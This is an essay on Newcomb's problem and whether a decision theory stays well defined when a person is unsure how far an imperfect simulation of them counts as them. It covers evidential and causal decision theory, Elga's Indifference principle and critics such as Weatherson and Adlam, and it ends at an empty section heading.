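# Whether a decision theory can be defined if identification with imperfect simulations of oneself is arbitrary

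## Newcomb's problem and the thought that you might be the simulation

Decision theory studies how people ought to choose when the outcomes of their options are uncertain. Its standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in which two readings of that rule give opposite advice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is, and many on each side think the other side is being silly.

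In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has guessed your choice in advance. According to one argument, if the predictor did this by simulating you, you could be the simulation, and that would change what you ought to do. But if the simulation is imperfect, nothing obvious determines how far it counts as you, and the argument's advice seems to depend on that.

### The boxes and the predictor

You stand in front of two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000 (K), and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined you and put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nobody changes the contents after that. You know all these rules, and you know that the predictor is usually right.

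| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever prediction was made, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only one. But the prediction is probably correct, and when it is, people who take one box end up with far more than people who take both.

### Evidential decision theory and the price of one-boxing

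Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the prediction is right, and assume it is the same whichever choice you make. If you take one box, the million is there with probability q, so you can expect qM. If you take both, you get K for certain and the million only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 − q, so you can expect (1 − q)M + K.

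Subtracting the second sum from the first gives (2q − 1)M − K. EDT therefore recommends one box whenever K is less than (2q − 1)M, which is the largest sure sum you should give up, according to EDT, in order to take one box. With K at $1,000, the condition is q > 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

| Accuracy q | Expected from one box | Expected from two | Price, (2q − 1)M |
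|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $0 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $800,000 |
| 1.00 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The row for 75% accuracy matches the figures that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give for such a predictor in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). They derive these figures by asking which plan you would want to commit to before the scenario began.

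Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this and thinks many people would still take one. According to EDT they would be right to, because at 60% accuracy taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the transparent box holds less than $200,000, and it holds $1,000.

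The calculation works only if q is the right figure for you, given everything you know about yourself. Neal shows how this can fail with a game-show story from the philosophical literature. A philosophy student learns that the show's oracle asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She also knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can conclude that the opaque box is empty before she has decided anything, so despite the oracle's excellent record, taking only that box would no longer be evidence for her that it is full. In a proper Newcomb problem, you have no such private information.

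### Why causal decision theory takes both boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. You choose after the predictor has set up the boxes, so your choice cannot change what is in them. Let p be your probability that the million is there. You can expect pM from one box and pM + K from two. The difference is K for every value of p, so under CDT you should take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

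This is reasoning by dominance, in which you choose an option because it beats the other in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where such reasoning fails. A student tells himself that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he may as well not study. He ignores the fact that studying affects whether he passes. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when your act has no influence on which state of the world you are in. Causal decision theorists hold that Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the prediction has already been made.

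EDT's defenders reply that one-boxers end up richer. The standard causalist answer is that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrational people, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have had nothing if they had left the $1,000 behind. Committed causalists hold this view even when the predictor is perfect, arguing that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million still gives up $1,000 they could have taken.

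### How a causal reasoner might take one box

All of this assumes that you are choosing after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. The simulation argument challenges that assumption but is compatible with the rest of CDT.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argues that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about you, because you could base the choice on anything. The narrator of his post thinks of a summer camp, counts the letters in a few remembered words, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Only a predictor with those memories could have foreseen this. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after a term in the theory of computation for problems that are as hard as any in their class. He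 concludes that a reliable predictor must be running a copy of you, so you cannot know whether you are the flesh-and-blood person or the copy, and you should take one box.

Neal (2006) presents the same idea in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a paper about how to reason from facts about your own place in the world. He had written it up about twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and he credits Aaronson and a second blogger, with the pseudonym Count Iblis, with finding it independently. Neal complains that philosophers had not asked how the predictor manages to be so accurate. If time travel is ruled out, the only plausible method he can think of is to measure your brain in great detail and simulate your thinking. On a functionalist view of the mind, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system works and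 not on what it is made of, the simulation is a conscious being that has your thoughts and believes it is standing in front of two boxes.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who came up with the argument independently, sets out the order of events. The predictor scans the person, then starts the simulation and presents it with a mock version of the problem. The predictor fills the real box or leaves it empty according to the simulation's choice, and only then does the person outside the simulation choose. Every influence runs forward in time. Some readers of the post objected that the argument must tacitly assume backward causation. Neal replied that you can treat the person and the simulation as two people making two decisions, and that the only odd feature is not knowing which of them you are. He compared it to knowing that you descend from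 somebody famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

Suppose the simulation is perfect, and you think you are equally likely to be the person outside or the simulation. Suppose also that, in either case, you care about how much money the person outside ends up with.

| | Causal effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|
| You are the person outside | $1,000 less, whatever the simulation chose |
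| You are the simulation | $1,000,000 more, whatever the person outside will choose |

With even odds, the expected gain from taking one box is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. Cooper and colleagues give the same figure. You can no longer choose by dominance, because two-boxing is better in the first row and worse in the second, and you do not know which row you are in. Like the student before his exam, you may well affect the thing you were treating as settled.

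A causal reasoner who accepts the argument will also give up more money to take one box. At even odds of being the simulation, they will still one-box if the $1,000 in the transparent box is replaced by any sure sum below $1,000,000. EDT's formula gives the same limit when q is 1, so for a perfect simulation the two theories agree on both the choice and the most money to give up for it.

The argument also deals with an old reason for two-boxing. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. The friend would urge you to take both, and it seems foolish to ignore advice you know a better-informed friend would give. Neal answers that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise you to take only one box.

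### What the argument takes for granted

The argument works only if you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. The predictor must therefore simulate your brain and also the room, the table and the pencil that might break while you are doing sums. Aaronson imagines a sceptic who offers to prove that he is real by pinching himself, and points out that the simulated sceptic would do the same. The simulation must also have experiences. If it were a mechanism with no inner life, you could tell from having thoughts that you were not the simulation. Neal accepts this, and says that prediction by such a mechanism should be treated like prediction from a statistical profile, where he favours two-boxing. He therefore takes one box only if he might be the simulation.

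With the standard payoffs, a probability of just over one in a thousand that you are the simulation is enough to favour taking one box, because the possible gain ($1,000,000) is a thousand times the possible loss ($1,000). Someone who finds functionalism unlikely but not absurd may therefore still have reason to take only one box.

The argument also requires the simulation to care about the person outside. The simulation will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. If you wouldn't care about the person outside were you the simulation, your choice would matter to you only if you were the person outside, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Aaronson stipulates that the simulation does care, telling a commenter who challenged him that your goal "by assumption" is to maximise the earnings of the you in the real world. *Simulation-aware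 causal decision theory* also assumes this, and admits that the theory may fail at this point.

Neal argues that a simulation with no sympathy for the person outside would be bizarre, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation is never sure that it isn't that person. He doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about a strictly present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future either. This is a fair point, but it depends on how closely the simulation and the person resemble each other, which is a matter of degree. In his 2006 paper, he offers a stronger alternative, that you may have meant all along to give the money to a good cause. A simulation with the same charitable aims would want the box filled whether or not it felt any kinship with the person who opens it.

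### A simulation that is only roughly like you

Exact simulation may be impossible. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown physical state without disturbing it, and Neal suspects that even a very good simulation of some people would quite often choose differently from the original, because a decision can depend on which memory comes to mind. He still expects accuracy close to 1 in any case where the argument applies. He finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough that you could not tell whether you were the simulation, yet right only 70% of the time, unless the errors occurred later, for example because a careless assistant filled the wrong box.

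Predictors can also be much cruder than this. One of Aaronson's commenters objected that the predictor has to forecast a single choice and might need only a small part of your brain to do it. The commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether you had heard of it and agreed with it. Such a predictor might do well, but it is hard to see how you could suspect that you were one of its records. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with a prediction even if it isn't literally a simulation, because what matters, on their view, is whether it behaves as you do. That reason is strong if the prediction always matches your behaviour, but weaker if it matches three times in four.

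At 75% accuracy, an evidential reasoner would pay up to $500,000. A causal reasoner who still gave even odds to being the simulation, and still cared fully about the person outside, would pay up to $1,000,000. Perhaps the odds should fall as the simulation becomes less like the person, and perhaps the concern should fall too. But how far should each fall when the predictor's model is somewhere between a perfect copy and a line in a file?

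## The objection that nothing fixes how far an imperfect model counts as you

The objection comes from a discussion under a forum post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Yudkowsky had a tentative theory on which you should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and he listed other problems it did not yet cover. One commenter, here called the defender, proposed to handle one of these, as well as Newcomb's problem, by supposing that you might be the predictor's simulation. A second commenter, here called the objector, disputed this.

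### How the exchange went

The defender began with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and superhumanly good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky thought you should pay, because someone who expected many such offers would want to be a person who pays. But he had no general theory of why you should pay when you know you won't get the million.

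The defender supposed that Omega predicts by running an accurate simulation of you, so you have a 50% chance of being the simulation. If you are, the real coin may have landed either way, so paying gives the person outside the simulation a 50% chance of receiving $1,000,000. If you are the person outside, paying costs you $1,000. The expected gain from paying is a quarter of $1,000,000 less half of $1,000, or $249,500 (the defender wrote $249,000, which looks like a slip). The defender thought the same reasoning would handle Newcomb's problem, but admitted that the theory seemed "a little too silly to be a real decision theory".

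The objector asked why the chance of being the simulation should be 50% and not 1% or 99%. The defender answered that there is one simulation and one real person, so the odds are even. The objector also asked what you should do if Omega worked differently, and the defender said the right choice might well be different. Finally, the objector asked why a simulation would care about the real you rather than its own future. The defender thought that when self-interested people try to do what is best for "me", they should be trying to do what is best for anyone with their identity. On this view, the simulation has your identity apart from perhaps ten seconds of experience since it started running, which the defender did not think should matter.

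One of the objector's complaints was that the defender's advice depends on how Omega works. The payoffs depend on your choice and the prediction, not on how Omega makes it, so the defender was giving different advice about the same outcomes. In the forum discussion *Omega lies*, a contributor points out that a predictor might foresee your reaction without simulating you, as a person can sometimes work out what a program will do without running it. Another contributor, in *Is Omega Impossible?*, imagines a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. It might do better than chance, since some people are honest. Neither predictor runs a simulation that you could be, so on the defender's theory you would have no reason to take one box, however good the predictor's record. I doubt this is the contradiction the objector claimed it was. Causal decision theorists already hold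 that your choice should depend on how outcomes come about, not only on which outcomes tend to go with which acts.

The complaint about imperfect predictors is more serious. The objector treats a perfect predictor as an idealisation, so as predictors improve, what you should do ought to approach what you should do when the predictor is perfect. The objector saw two possibilities on the defender's theory when Omega is slightly imperfect. You might stop identifying with the simulation as soon as it is no longer exact, in which case your choice changes suddenly. Or you might identify with it a little less, in which case you need to answer subjective questions about the value of things that are almost like you and may not be conscious.

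The objector later restated this in terms of money, arguing that any solution to the problem of consciousness will be arbitrary, and so will any rule that connects how much a thing is like you with how far you identify with it. The amount you would pay therefore becomes "multivalued" once Omega is imperfect, and the objector said that a multivalued function is "not actually a function. Do not use." In mathematics, a function has exactly one output for each input, so a theory that defines a price should give one price for each predictor. The defender did not see why identification had to be arbitrary. If it was, the defender asked, why would it be acceptable for your identification with imperfect copies to be arbitrary, but not for your actions to depend arbitrarily on how close to perfect Omega is?

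### What you should pay if you might be the model

Neither commenter wrote down a formula, but one is easy to derive for Newcomb's problem. Let the model be whatever the predictor runs or consults that stands for you. Three quantities matter:

- c is your credence, or subjective probability, that you are the model.
- L is how much you would care, as the model, about a dollar for the person outside. It is 1 if you would care as much as you care about a dollar for yourself, and 0 if you would not care at all.
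- e is the model's influence, meaning how much the probability that the opaque box is full goes up if the model takes one box instead of two.

Suppose the transparent box holds a sure sum S. If you are the model, taking one box adds e × M to what the person outside can expect, and this is worth L × e × M to you. You lose nothing by leaving the transparent box behind, because the money in the mock version of the problem is not real. If you are the person outside, taking one box costs you S. Weighting each case by its probability, you should take one box when

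c × L × e × M > (1 − c) × S.

Dividing both sides by 1 − c gives the price, the most you should give up to take one box:

price = [c/(1 − c)] × L × e × M = w × e × M.

The identification weight w is the odds that you are the model multiplied by your concern for the person outside. It equals 1 when the odds are even and your concern is full.

The influence e depends on how the predictor works, not on whether a model counts as you. One commenter in the same discussion imagined a penniless friend, Bill, who creates a simulation of you facing Omega's request for $1,000. Omega itself predicts your answer without making a conscious simulation. You might well be Bill's simulation, but nothing Bill does affects what Omega pays out. The defender saw no reason to hand over the money, and calculated that paying would lose you $500 on average. A model like Bill's has an e of 0, so the price is zero whatever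 w is.

Mistakes made after the simulation has chosen also reduce e. Suppose that one time in ten, the careless assistant Neal imagined does the opposite of what the simulation's choice calls for. The opaque box is then full 90% of the time if the simulation takes one box and 10% of the time if it takes two, so e is 0.8. If the simulation is perfect and w is 1, the price is $800,000. Suppose instead that the assistant is careful, but the simulation chooses differently from you one time in ten. Its choice determines what is in the box, so e is 1. Both predictors are right 90% of the time, but with the careful assistant the price is w × $1,000,000, which you cannot calculate without knowing w for a simulation that is only roughly like you.

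The next table shows the results for different values of w when e is 1. Its last two columns compare the usual $1,000 in the transparent box with a much larger sum.

| Identification weight w | Price | Choice if the sure sum is $1,000 | Choice if the sure sum is $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | One box | One box |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | One box | One box |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | One box | Two boxes |
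| 0.001 | $1,000 | Either | Two boxes |
| 0 | $0 | Two boxes | Two boxes |

With $1,000 in the transparent box, the choice changes only if w is below 0.001. Someone who thinks a rough simulation counts half as much as you and someone who thinks it counts a tenth as much will therefore both take one box in the standard problem. They would choose differently if the sure sum were $400,000. The objector was talking about willingness to pay, which does change with every change in w.

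The formula allows w to rise above 1. If your credence that you are the model is 1%, as the objector suggested it might be, the odds are 1 to 99, and with full concern the price is about $10,100. If your credence is 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the price is $99,000,000, which nobody planning ahead would agree to pay for a box that never holds more than $1,000,000. So the objector was right to ask where the 50% comes from. Counting the simulations is not a safe answer because, as another commenter noticed, a predictor that ran two of them would raise your credence to two-thirds.

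### A sudden jump or a gradual decline

Suppose that only an exact model counts as you. Then w is 1 for an exact model and 0 for any other, and the price drops from $1,000,000 to nothing if the simulation is missing one childhood memory. The defender can't draw the line at exactness, though it is a natural place for one, because they have already said that ten seconds of separate experience make no difference. Neal also says that exact simulation may be physically impossible. If it is, someone who knew this and drew the line at exactness would never take one box for the defender's reason.

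The jump might show up less often in people's choices than the objector feared, because people would rarely be sure whether the model was exact. Someone with a 0.5% credence that they are an exact model, and with full concern for the person outside, should be willing to give up as much as $5,025, and so should take one box in the standard problem. But if they then learned that the model was missing one memory, they would have to take both boxes, and one missing memory seems a very small reason to switch.

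The difference between exact and inexact copies also matters in anthropic problems, where people must decide without knowing which of several people they are or which of several moments they are in. In his report on anthropic decision theory, Stuart Armstrong finds that a few principles settle many of these problems if the agents are identical, including Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes up without knowing whether it is her first awakening. The same approach fails for agents who are not identical. Armstrong extends the theory to them as naturally as he can, but he claims only that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. This suggests that reasoning about exact copies isn't enough to work out the right treatment of near-copies, though it doesn't show that every extension is arbitrary.

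Now suppose that w declines gradually as the model becomes less like you. Pretend for now that there is an agreed measure of likeness, s, which is 1 for an exact model and 0 for one with nothing in common with you. The objector wanted the price to approach $1,000,000 as the model approaches perfection, and many rules meet that condition. The table gives four, with e equal to 1.

| Rule for w | Price when s = 0.99 | Price when s = 0.9 |
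|---|---|---|
| w = s | $990,000 | $900,000 |
| w = s² | $980,100 | $810,000 |
| w = s¹⁰ | $904,382 | $348,678 |
| w = s¹⁰⁰ | $366,032 | $27 |

All four rules are smooth and agree about exact models, but at a likeness of 0.9 their prices run from $900,000 down to $27. Someone who followed the steepest rule would take both boxes even in the standard problem. So a defender can easily avoid the sudden jump, but that doesn't help them choose among the smooth rules. A rule that counts models fully above some threshold, say a likeness of 0.95, and not at all below it would be worse than any of these, because it brings back the jump at an arbitrary point.

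### Likeness, consciousness and continuity

The objector's complaint runs together several doubts about w, which have different causes and affect the formula in different ways.

One problem is that there is no agreed measure of likeness, though I pretended above that there was. In Aaronson's story, the narrator's choice depended on the number of letters in a few remembered words. It is hard to say whether a simulation that has your temperament but has never heard of the summer camp is more like you than one that has all your memories but is slightly more cautious. The two also affect w differently. If you remember the camp and know that the simulation doesn't, you can conclude that you are not the simulation. Your credence c then falls to 0, and the price falls with it, even if the simulation is like you in every other way. But you might not be able to detect a slight difference in caution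 by introspection. Your credence could then stay at one half, and w would fall only if the simulation cared less about the person outside.

Doubt about whether the model is conscious also affects c, because you are not the model if it has no experiences. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the model is conscious. You might split that 50% equally between being the model and being the person outside, which gives you a credence of 25% that you are the model and, with full concern, a price of $333,333. Or you might weight each candidate by the probability that it is conscious. The person outside then gets a weight of 1 and the model a weight of 0.5, so your credence is one-third and the price is $500,000. Philosophers disagree about which method is right for self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who, where or when you are). But being unsure whether the model is conscious doesn't make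 the answer arbitrary, since there may be a fact about it and you may have evidence. The objector also claimed that any solution to the problem of consciousness will be arbitrary, but gave no argument for that.

The objector's remaining doubt was about continuity, which is important to their sense of self. They would not be content to be thrown into the sun and then simulated perfectly, down to the atom. They suggested defining "me" by continuity or by causal interactions, so that even an exact clone would not count as you. On such a definition, a perfect simulation might have no special concern for the person outside, in which case L and the price would both be 0. This would undermine the simulation argument even for a perfect predictor.

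We can easily describe exact copies who do not care about each other. The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a woman who can press a button that makes a computer simulate a thousand identical copies of her, each facing a choice that she could not tell apart from her own. The post stipulates that none of them gains anything from how well the others do, so L is 0 for all of them. You therefore cannot work out the right value of L from how closely a model resembles you, even when it is an exact copy.

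The defender replied that the simulation is psychologically contiguous with you when it starts and doesn't run long enough to become very different. The sun example also doesn't fit here, because it is about whether you would accept a simulation as a replacement for yourself. The simulation argument requires only that the simulation would want the person outside to get the money. You can want your sister to be rich without believing that you would survive your own death if she stayed alive. Continuity is therefore a serious problem for the argument only if you care about nobody except the person you are continuous with.

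### Whether causal decision theory also needs a theory of identity

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier made a similar demand, in a discussion under the post *What Program Are You?* about decision theories on which you should choose as if you controlled everything that runs the same program as you. A positive theory, which describes how people actually behave, may well depend on what they happen to identify with. But Hanson argued that a normative theory, which is about how agents ought to behave, needs a normative account of identity if identity is central to it. Applied to the simulation argument, this means that someone has to establish how far people ought to identify with a rough simulation, rather than just ask them how far they do and calculate their price from the answer.

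Another commenter replied that causal decision theory needs a theory of identity too, because it has to start from a list of your options. The commenter's example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theorists assume that you are one of the two players, with two options. If you identified with both players, you would have four options, one for each pair of choices, and you would presumably pick the pair in which both cooperate. The theory's rule for comparing options doesn't show that this list is wrong.

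This seems right to me, but it only partly answers Hanson. Causal decision theorists usually need only a yes or no answer to whether something is you, and almost everyone agrees the answer is yes for one human body and no for all others. The defender needs a number, and needs it for things people have no settled way of thinking about. Still, causal decision theorists can't avoid the question entirely. If the predictor uses an exact and conscious simulation, and you can't tell whether you are that simulation, then the causal effects of your choice depend on which one you are. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in that situation, with $1,000 in the transparent one, is committed to w being at most 0.001.

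## The view that facts or preferences fix the degree of identification

The defender saw no reason to grant the objector's assumption that any value of w would be arbitrary. The weight combines the probability that you are the model with how much you, as the model, care about the person outside. Whether you are the model is a question of fact, so your evidence may settle how confident you should be. How much you care about someone isn't a question of fact in the same way, but decision theorists usually take people's preferences as given.

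### Equal credence for predicaments that feel the same

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, Elga (2004) argues that the evidence settles the degree of identification. In his example, Dr Evil is on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of his battlestation, whose experiences are always indistinguishable from his. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and so he should surrender.

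Elga calls two predicaments similar if they belong to the same possible world and involve the same apparent memories and experiences, so that nobody could tell them apart from the inside. His principle, Indifference, is that similar predicaments deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat as to being an ordinary person, which Elga thinks is absurd. Dr Evil's case meets the restriction, because he knows that both he and the duplicate exist and is unsure only which of them he is.

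Elga's argument for Indifference uses a biased coin. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they duplicate him, and the two wake up in indistinguishable states. Suppose Al then learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga says he should still be 10% confident of heads. He supports this with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Al knew beforehand that someone would wake up feeling just like this either way, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking up.

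The rest is arithmetic. Let a be Al's credence, before he learns anything about the coin, that he is Al. His credence in heads, once he has the extra information, is

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)],

which equals 0.1 only if a is one half. If he trusted his memories and was 90% confident of being Al, he would end up 50% confident that a coin heavily biased towards tails had landed heads.

In Newcomb's problem, Indifference supports the defender's claim that you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original when the predictor runs one simulation that feels just like you. It doesn't support the defender's claim about concern. Dr Evil surrenders because he may be the one who gets tortured, whereas a simulation gains nothing for itself by taking one box.

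Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence, which is that Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in states matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of the brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by installing thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could then install millions.

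A participant in the forum exchange used a similar idea to object to the defender's view. Omega asks for $101 if the coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, gives $100 to anyone it predicts would have paid. It runs two simulations. If you are twice as likely to be a simulation as the person outside, paying seems worthwhile, because twice $100 is more than $101. But anyone who kept paying would lose 50 cents a game on average. The defender answered that the two simulations can't each control Omega's decision, so you have to pay twice in simulation for the person outside to be paid once.

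This answer works in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs n simulations and follows one picked at random. The odds that you are a simulation are n to 1, but each simulation has an influence of only 1/n, so with full concern the price is $1,000,000 for every n. But suppose instead that the predictor runs two simulations and fills the box only if both take one box. If you are confident that the other simulation will take one box, your own influence as a simulation is 1, and the price is $2,000,000, which is more than the box can hold. Even odds for each pair of predicaments therefore don't guarantee a sensible price.

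### Feeling the same and acting differently

Elga defines similarity by what two people's experiences are like at a given time, so similar people may do different things next. If decisions depend partly on chance events in the brain, or on differences too slight to feel, Dr Evil might surrender while his duplicate holds out.

A simulation could share all your experiences up to the moment of choice and still choose differently three times in ten. Indifference would still give you even odds of being the simulation. If the simulation cares about your payoff as much as you do, and its choice decides what goes in the box, you should be willing to give up as much as $1,000,000 to take one box. An evidential decision theorist would give up no more than $400,000, because the predictor is right only 70% of the time. So when the simulation is imperfect only in how it behaves, Indifference gives a definite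 answer, though the objector may not like it.

If the model's experiences differ from yours, Indifference is less helpful. Weatherson (2005) raises this difficulty in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* by imagining that Dr Evil duplicates a student called Dakota 999 times. He puts the thousand Dakotas in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow, and back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring colours apart, so Indifference seems to require each Dakota to give equal credence to the two cells in every neighbouring pair. A Dakota who can see that her walls are green would then have to be as confident of being in the red cell, number 500, as in the green cell, number 0.

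Weatherson thinks Elga has two adequate replies. He could deny that neighbouring colours are indistinguishable, or he could count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Under either reply, neighbouring Dakotas are not in similar predicaments, so Indifference doesn't apply to them. The same would be true of a series of models running from an exact copy of you to a crude profile, each very slightly different from the last. Indifference gives even odds for the exact copy, but it doesn't determine how quickly the odds should fall along the series.

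### Whether anything requires even odds

Weatherson's main objection, which also applies to perfect duplicates, is that someone who doesn't know which duplicate he is faces uncertainty rather than risk. Weatherson follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in drawing this distinction. A roulette player faces risk, because he has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to give a definite probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century, so Weatherson calls the attack uncertain.

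On this view, a rational person's state of mind may correspond to a range of probabilities. Symmetry requires only that Dr Evil have the same range for being himself as for being the duplicate. He could have 0.5 for each, or 0.2 to 0.8 for each. The table applies some of Weatherson's ranges to a simulation with an influence of 1, assuming full concern for the person outside.

| Credence that you are the simulation | Odds | Price |
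|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 | $666,667 to $1,500,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 4 | $250,000 to $4,000,000 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 upwards | $0 upwards, with no limit |

Someone whose probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8 should still take one box in the standard problem, because every probability in that range supports it. If the sure sum were $400,000, some of those probabilities would support taking one box and others taking both. The objector's multivalued price would then arise even for a perfect simulation.

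Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in the argument about Al. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this, but she knows nothing about the six horses. She then hears Mack celebrating and realises that he has won. Her credence that the die landed on 2 was 1/6, but it should now match her credence that horse 2 won, which has no precise value. Weatherson thinks the same happens to Al's credence in heads when he wakes up and learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Al has no reason to raise or lower that credence, but it doesn't follow that it should stay at exactly 10%.

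This seems a good reply to the coin argument, though it doesn't show that 0.5 would be an unreasonable credence. Weatherson admits that his case against Indifference isn't conclusive. Some philosophers would reject even odds for a different reason. They hold that your evidence includes whatever you know about your surroundings, so two people whose experiences feel the same may have different evidence. On that view, the person outside might have evidence that he is outside, although the simulation would wrongly think it had that evidence too.

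In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that nothing except perhaps consistency constrains purely self-locating credences. If you wake up without knowing the time, she calls your uncertainty superficially self-locating, because it is partly about the world: some biological process determined when you woke. Dr Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because he could know every physical fact about himself and his duplicate and still wonder which one he was. We can check the assumption that a die is fair by examining the die or rolling it many times, but no process put Dr Evil in one body and not the other, so there is nothing to examine. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help either, because if you could follow one person through the repetitions, you could identify them by their history, and the uncertainty would no longer be purely self-locating.

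Adlam argues that in decisions, these credences only express what people care about. Suppose researchers make five copies of a sleeping woman, randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number. A year later, each copy bets on what her number is before she can tell how heavy she is. The copies can't tell themselves apart, so they all bet the same way. If they want the most winnings in total, they will all bet on 1, as if each were equally likely to be any of the five. If they care about each copy's winnings in proportion to her body mass, they will all bet on 10, as if each were most likely to be the heaviest. Weighting people by mass is peculiar, but Adlam's point is that no evidence would show that the copies had the wrong credences.

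If she is right, the odds in w are another measure of concern. The price formula fits this reading because the price depends only on the product of the odds and the concern. Someone with even odds and half concern will pay up to $500,000, as will someone with a credence of one-third and full concern.

But choices often fail to separate beliefs from preferences. A man who won't bet on rain may think rain is unlikely, or he may care less about money on wet days. His belief about the weather is still not a preference. Adlam can answer that weather records bear on the belief about rain, but nothing similar bears on whether you are Dr Evil. Even so, if the Force had made 99 duplicates and was about to torture them all, each person reading the message would have good reason to be frightened. It is hard to believe that how frightened they ought to be depends only on whom they care about.

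Adlam's argument covers only people whose experiences are identical. As far as the odds are concerned, it therefore applies most clearly to perfect simulations, whereas the objector expected the trouble to begin with imperfect ones. Suppose you know that the predictor's scan always loses one memory, but not which one. Either the person outside has exactly your memories and the model has one fewer, or the model has exactly your memories and the person outside has one more. These are different ways the world could be, and facts about people's memories and the predictor's methods bear on which is likelier. There may still be disputes about how to turn those facts into a credence about which one you are, but you have some evidence to reason from.

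### A model with no experiences

Facts about consciousness could also settle the odds. Functional decision theorists hold that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision algorithm everywhere it runs. Critics object that you can't affect a prediction someone has already made, and functional decision theorists sometimes reply that you might be the algorithm the predictor is running. The essay *Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes the theory, argues that we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious, and that since you know you are conscious, you know you aren't the algorithm.

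One reader objected that if you can tell that you are conscious and the simulation is not, this noticeable difference influences your decision, so the simulation would predict your choice poorly. But this follows only if the simulation doesn't reproduce whatever effect your consciousness has on your choice. An unconscious simulation might go through every step that leads you to say "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", and then take both boxes just as you do. It would predict you perfectly even though you were right that you are not the simulation.

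The essay's argument therefore succeeds against any model that has no experiences, which Neal had already conceded. But it doesn't help the objector, because it gives a definite price of $0. The essay also stipulates that the model is unconscious, and whether that is true of a detailed simulation of a human brain is one of the things in dispute.

The essay adds that decision theorists generally assume people are self-interested. If you were the algorithm, you would care about yourself and not about someone in the real world, so the algorithm's output wouldn't matter to you. This challenges the concern in w, and no fact about who is conscious can answer it.

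### Survival as a matter of degree

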